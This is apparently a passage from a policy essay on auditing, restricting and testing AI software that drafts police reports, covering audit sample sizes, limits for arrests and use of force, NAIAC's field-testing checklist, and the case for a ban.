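Suppose a department expects 5% of its signed reports to contain a material error and wants to estimate the true rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula is:

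reports to check = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456.2

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, 0.05 is the expected error rate, 0.95 is the share of reports without an error, and 0.02 is the margin. Rounding up gives 457 reports. If the auditor finds material errors in 23 of them, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%.

A department that produces fewer reports can check fewer of them and still cover the same share. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 45 minutes per report, which is enough time to watch a half-hour recording and compare it with the text.

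| Signed reports per year | Reports to audit | Auditor's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 457 | 343 |
| 10,000 | 437 | 328 |
| 1,000 | 314 | 236 |
| 500 | 239 | 179 |

For the department with 10,000 reports, this is about a sixth of one person's working year. It might take less, since recordings in a London trial averaged about 15 minutes, based on totals that Mustafa and Husain cite. The department with 500 reports would have to audit nearly half of them. Small departments could instead share an auditor who samples from their combined reports, but the result would not show which department had the problem.

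The sample has to be larger if errors are more common. With a true error rate of 10%, checking 457 reports would give a margin of 2.8 points, and reducing the margin to two points would take 865 reports. Auditors miss errors too, and in the study of AI-drafted medical notes the measured failure rate depended heavily on how strict the reviewers were. A second auditor should therefore repeat some of the checks independently. Neither auditor can find what the camera did not record, and Mustafa and Husain caution that a supported event is "faithful to the record, not necessarily to what happened".

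An audit is a poor way to correct individual reports. If 500 of the 10,000 reports contain a material error, auditing 437 would find about 22 of them and miss the other 478. The department would have to tell the prosecutor about the errors it found, and the prosecutor might have to tell the defence, so the audit should happen within days, before defendants plead guilty. The duty to disclose errors may be one reason departments hesitate to audit.

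An auditor can sample from all of a department's reports without first having a list of the AI-assisted ones, then look up which of the sampled reports involved AI.

### Keeping AI out of some cases

A department can also ban AI drafts for incidents where an error would do the most harm or where the software works badly. The City of Boulder tells residents that drafts can be worse for chaotic incidents, long interviews and serious crimes, and when several people speak at once. Yet its police use Draft One for everything. They began with minor crimes such as shoplifting, and the district attorney's office then asked them to expand its use, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. Redfearn told the US Department of Justice that officers had since used it in a violent domestic case and a sexual assault case.

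Other departments have made the same choice. Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that agencies and district attorneys were "rapidly turning off the restrictions", and that most agencies using the software at the time used it on all incidents.

It would be better to ban AI drafts for any arrest, as Oklahoma City does, and for any use of force than to base the limit on how serious the charge is. A minor case may rest on the report alone, and although serious cases usually have more evidence, a mistake in one can send someone to prison for years. An arrest puts a person's liberty at stake whatever the charge. Whether force was lawful depends largely on what the officer saw and believed at the time, which a microphone doesn't record.

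This rule is easy to administer, and a department can check compliance by comparing its arrest and use-of-force records with the software's audit log. However, it gives up the time savings on what are often the longest reports. It also misses cases where the arrest comes after the report. An officer may use AI to write up a theft with no suspect, and a detective may arrest somebody for it a month later. By then the officer's memory has faded and he has already read the draft. If officers recorded their own accounts before every AI draft, the detective would at least have an account that the software hadn't influenced.

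### Testing the software before buying it

Most departments learn how well a drafting tool works from its vendor, or from other departments that like it. *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), a draft by a subcommittee of NAIAC, the US government's advisory committee on AI, offers a checklist for evaluating such tools independently. The subcommittee's members included a Miami police chief's deputy, an executive at the data company Palantir and a lawyer from the ACLU.

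Under the checklist, a department first describes what its officers do without the tool, as a baseline. It then chooses the most rigorous test it can manage. Blind randomised trials rank highest, followed by ordinary randomised trials, rollouts that reach different areas at different times, comparisons with a place that has not adopted the tool, before-and-after comparisons, and matched case studies. Officers will know whether they had an AI draft, but a trial can still be blind if the people who grade the reports do not.

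NAIAC also asks for a measure of the truth independent of the tool. For police reports, this means the recording, plus the officer's early account of whatever the camera missed. The Manchester trial was randomised but measured only time, so it would have met the standard for design but not for accuracy. The checklist also includes error rates by demographic group, which would show whether the software makes more mistakes with some dialects. Measuring these is expensive because each group needs a sample large enough for a useful estimate.

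It would be wasteful for every agency to test the software separately. The Federation wants the Justice Department's research arm to develop a method, test every product and major update, and publish the results, much as a federal laboratory already does for facial recognition. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found that error rates varied between products and between types of report. In one assault case, the software wrote that the victim had refused to go to a medical facility, when its input recorded only that the victim had not gone.

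Each department would then introduce the software in phases, starting with a few willing officers and expanding only if the results were good. Under NAIAC's proposal, federal agencies would publish their test plans and results even when they decide against a tool. An agency could skip testing if another had already tested the tool under the same rules and in similar conditions.

Testing a product before buying it can save a department far more than the test costs. Adams told RTI that the department in his trial was quoted a price for Draft One alone of about 11% of its budget after payroll. A package with other Axon products would have cost over $500,000, or 23%. After the unfunded trial found no time savings, the department did not buy either one.

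### Whether to use the tools at all

The ACLU and EFF think police should not use AI to draft reports. Matthew Guariglia of EFF said "There are just too many questions left unanswered," and EFF later called the reports "unproven, untransparent, and downright irresponsible". Stanley argues for the ACLU that AI is unreliable and biased, that using it makes officers' memories less valuable as independent evidence, that the software is secret, and that officers lose the discipline that comes from having to explain a stop or search in writing.

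Some of these objections have at least partial remedies. Saving the first draft shows what the software wrote, and an early account preserves the officer's memory. The secrecy of the prompts is harder to fix. Stanley warns that a hidden prompt could instruct the model to avoid portraying the officer as violating the Constitution, and that nobody outside the company would know. Adams, who is much friendlier to the technology, also told RTI that the public interest in seeing these instructions outweighs the vendor's claim to secrecy.

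In August 2026 Stanley added that a company that drafts police reports may also sell equipment that appears in them, and may want the reports to omit that equipment or describe it favorably. Axon, for example, could lose sales if reports often described its Tasers failing. This incentive doesn't show that any vendor has skewed its reports, but auditors should check whether drafts mention the equipment that officers used.

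The strongest argument for a ban may be that nearly every remedy described here takes time. The best trial found no time savings even without these checks, so a department that wants only to save time has little reason to buy such a tool. Other benefits could still justify buying one, such as help for officers with dyslexia or the inclusion of details that a tired officer would have left out.

Under a ban, officers would write reports themselves, and those reports have problems too. Adams told RTI that complaints about them go back a hundred years. He said he had never seen spelling get an officer into trouble in cross-examination, but that wrong or missing facts often do. Supervisors in his blind test rejected most reports whether or not AI had helped, and the experts in the comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues rated reports written without the software no more complete than those written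 with it. When the auditor in Las Cruces urged supervisors to review AI-assisted reports carefully, the police chief told the Albuquerque Journal that supervisors had needed to scrutinise reports before the technology arrived.

He is right, which is a reason to audit both kinds of report. If auditors checked only AI-assisted reports, an officer could avoid them by pasting in a draft without a notice. Auditing both would also show whether AI-assisted reports contain more material errors than the ones they replace, which neither the vendors nor their critics can say now. If the department assigned incidents to the two methods at random and audited 457 reports of each kind, it would have about a four in five chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10%. At 45 minutes per report, the audit would take one auditor about a third of a year.
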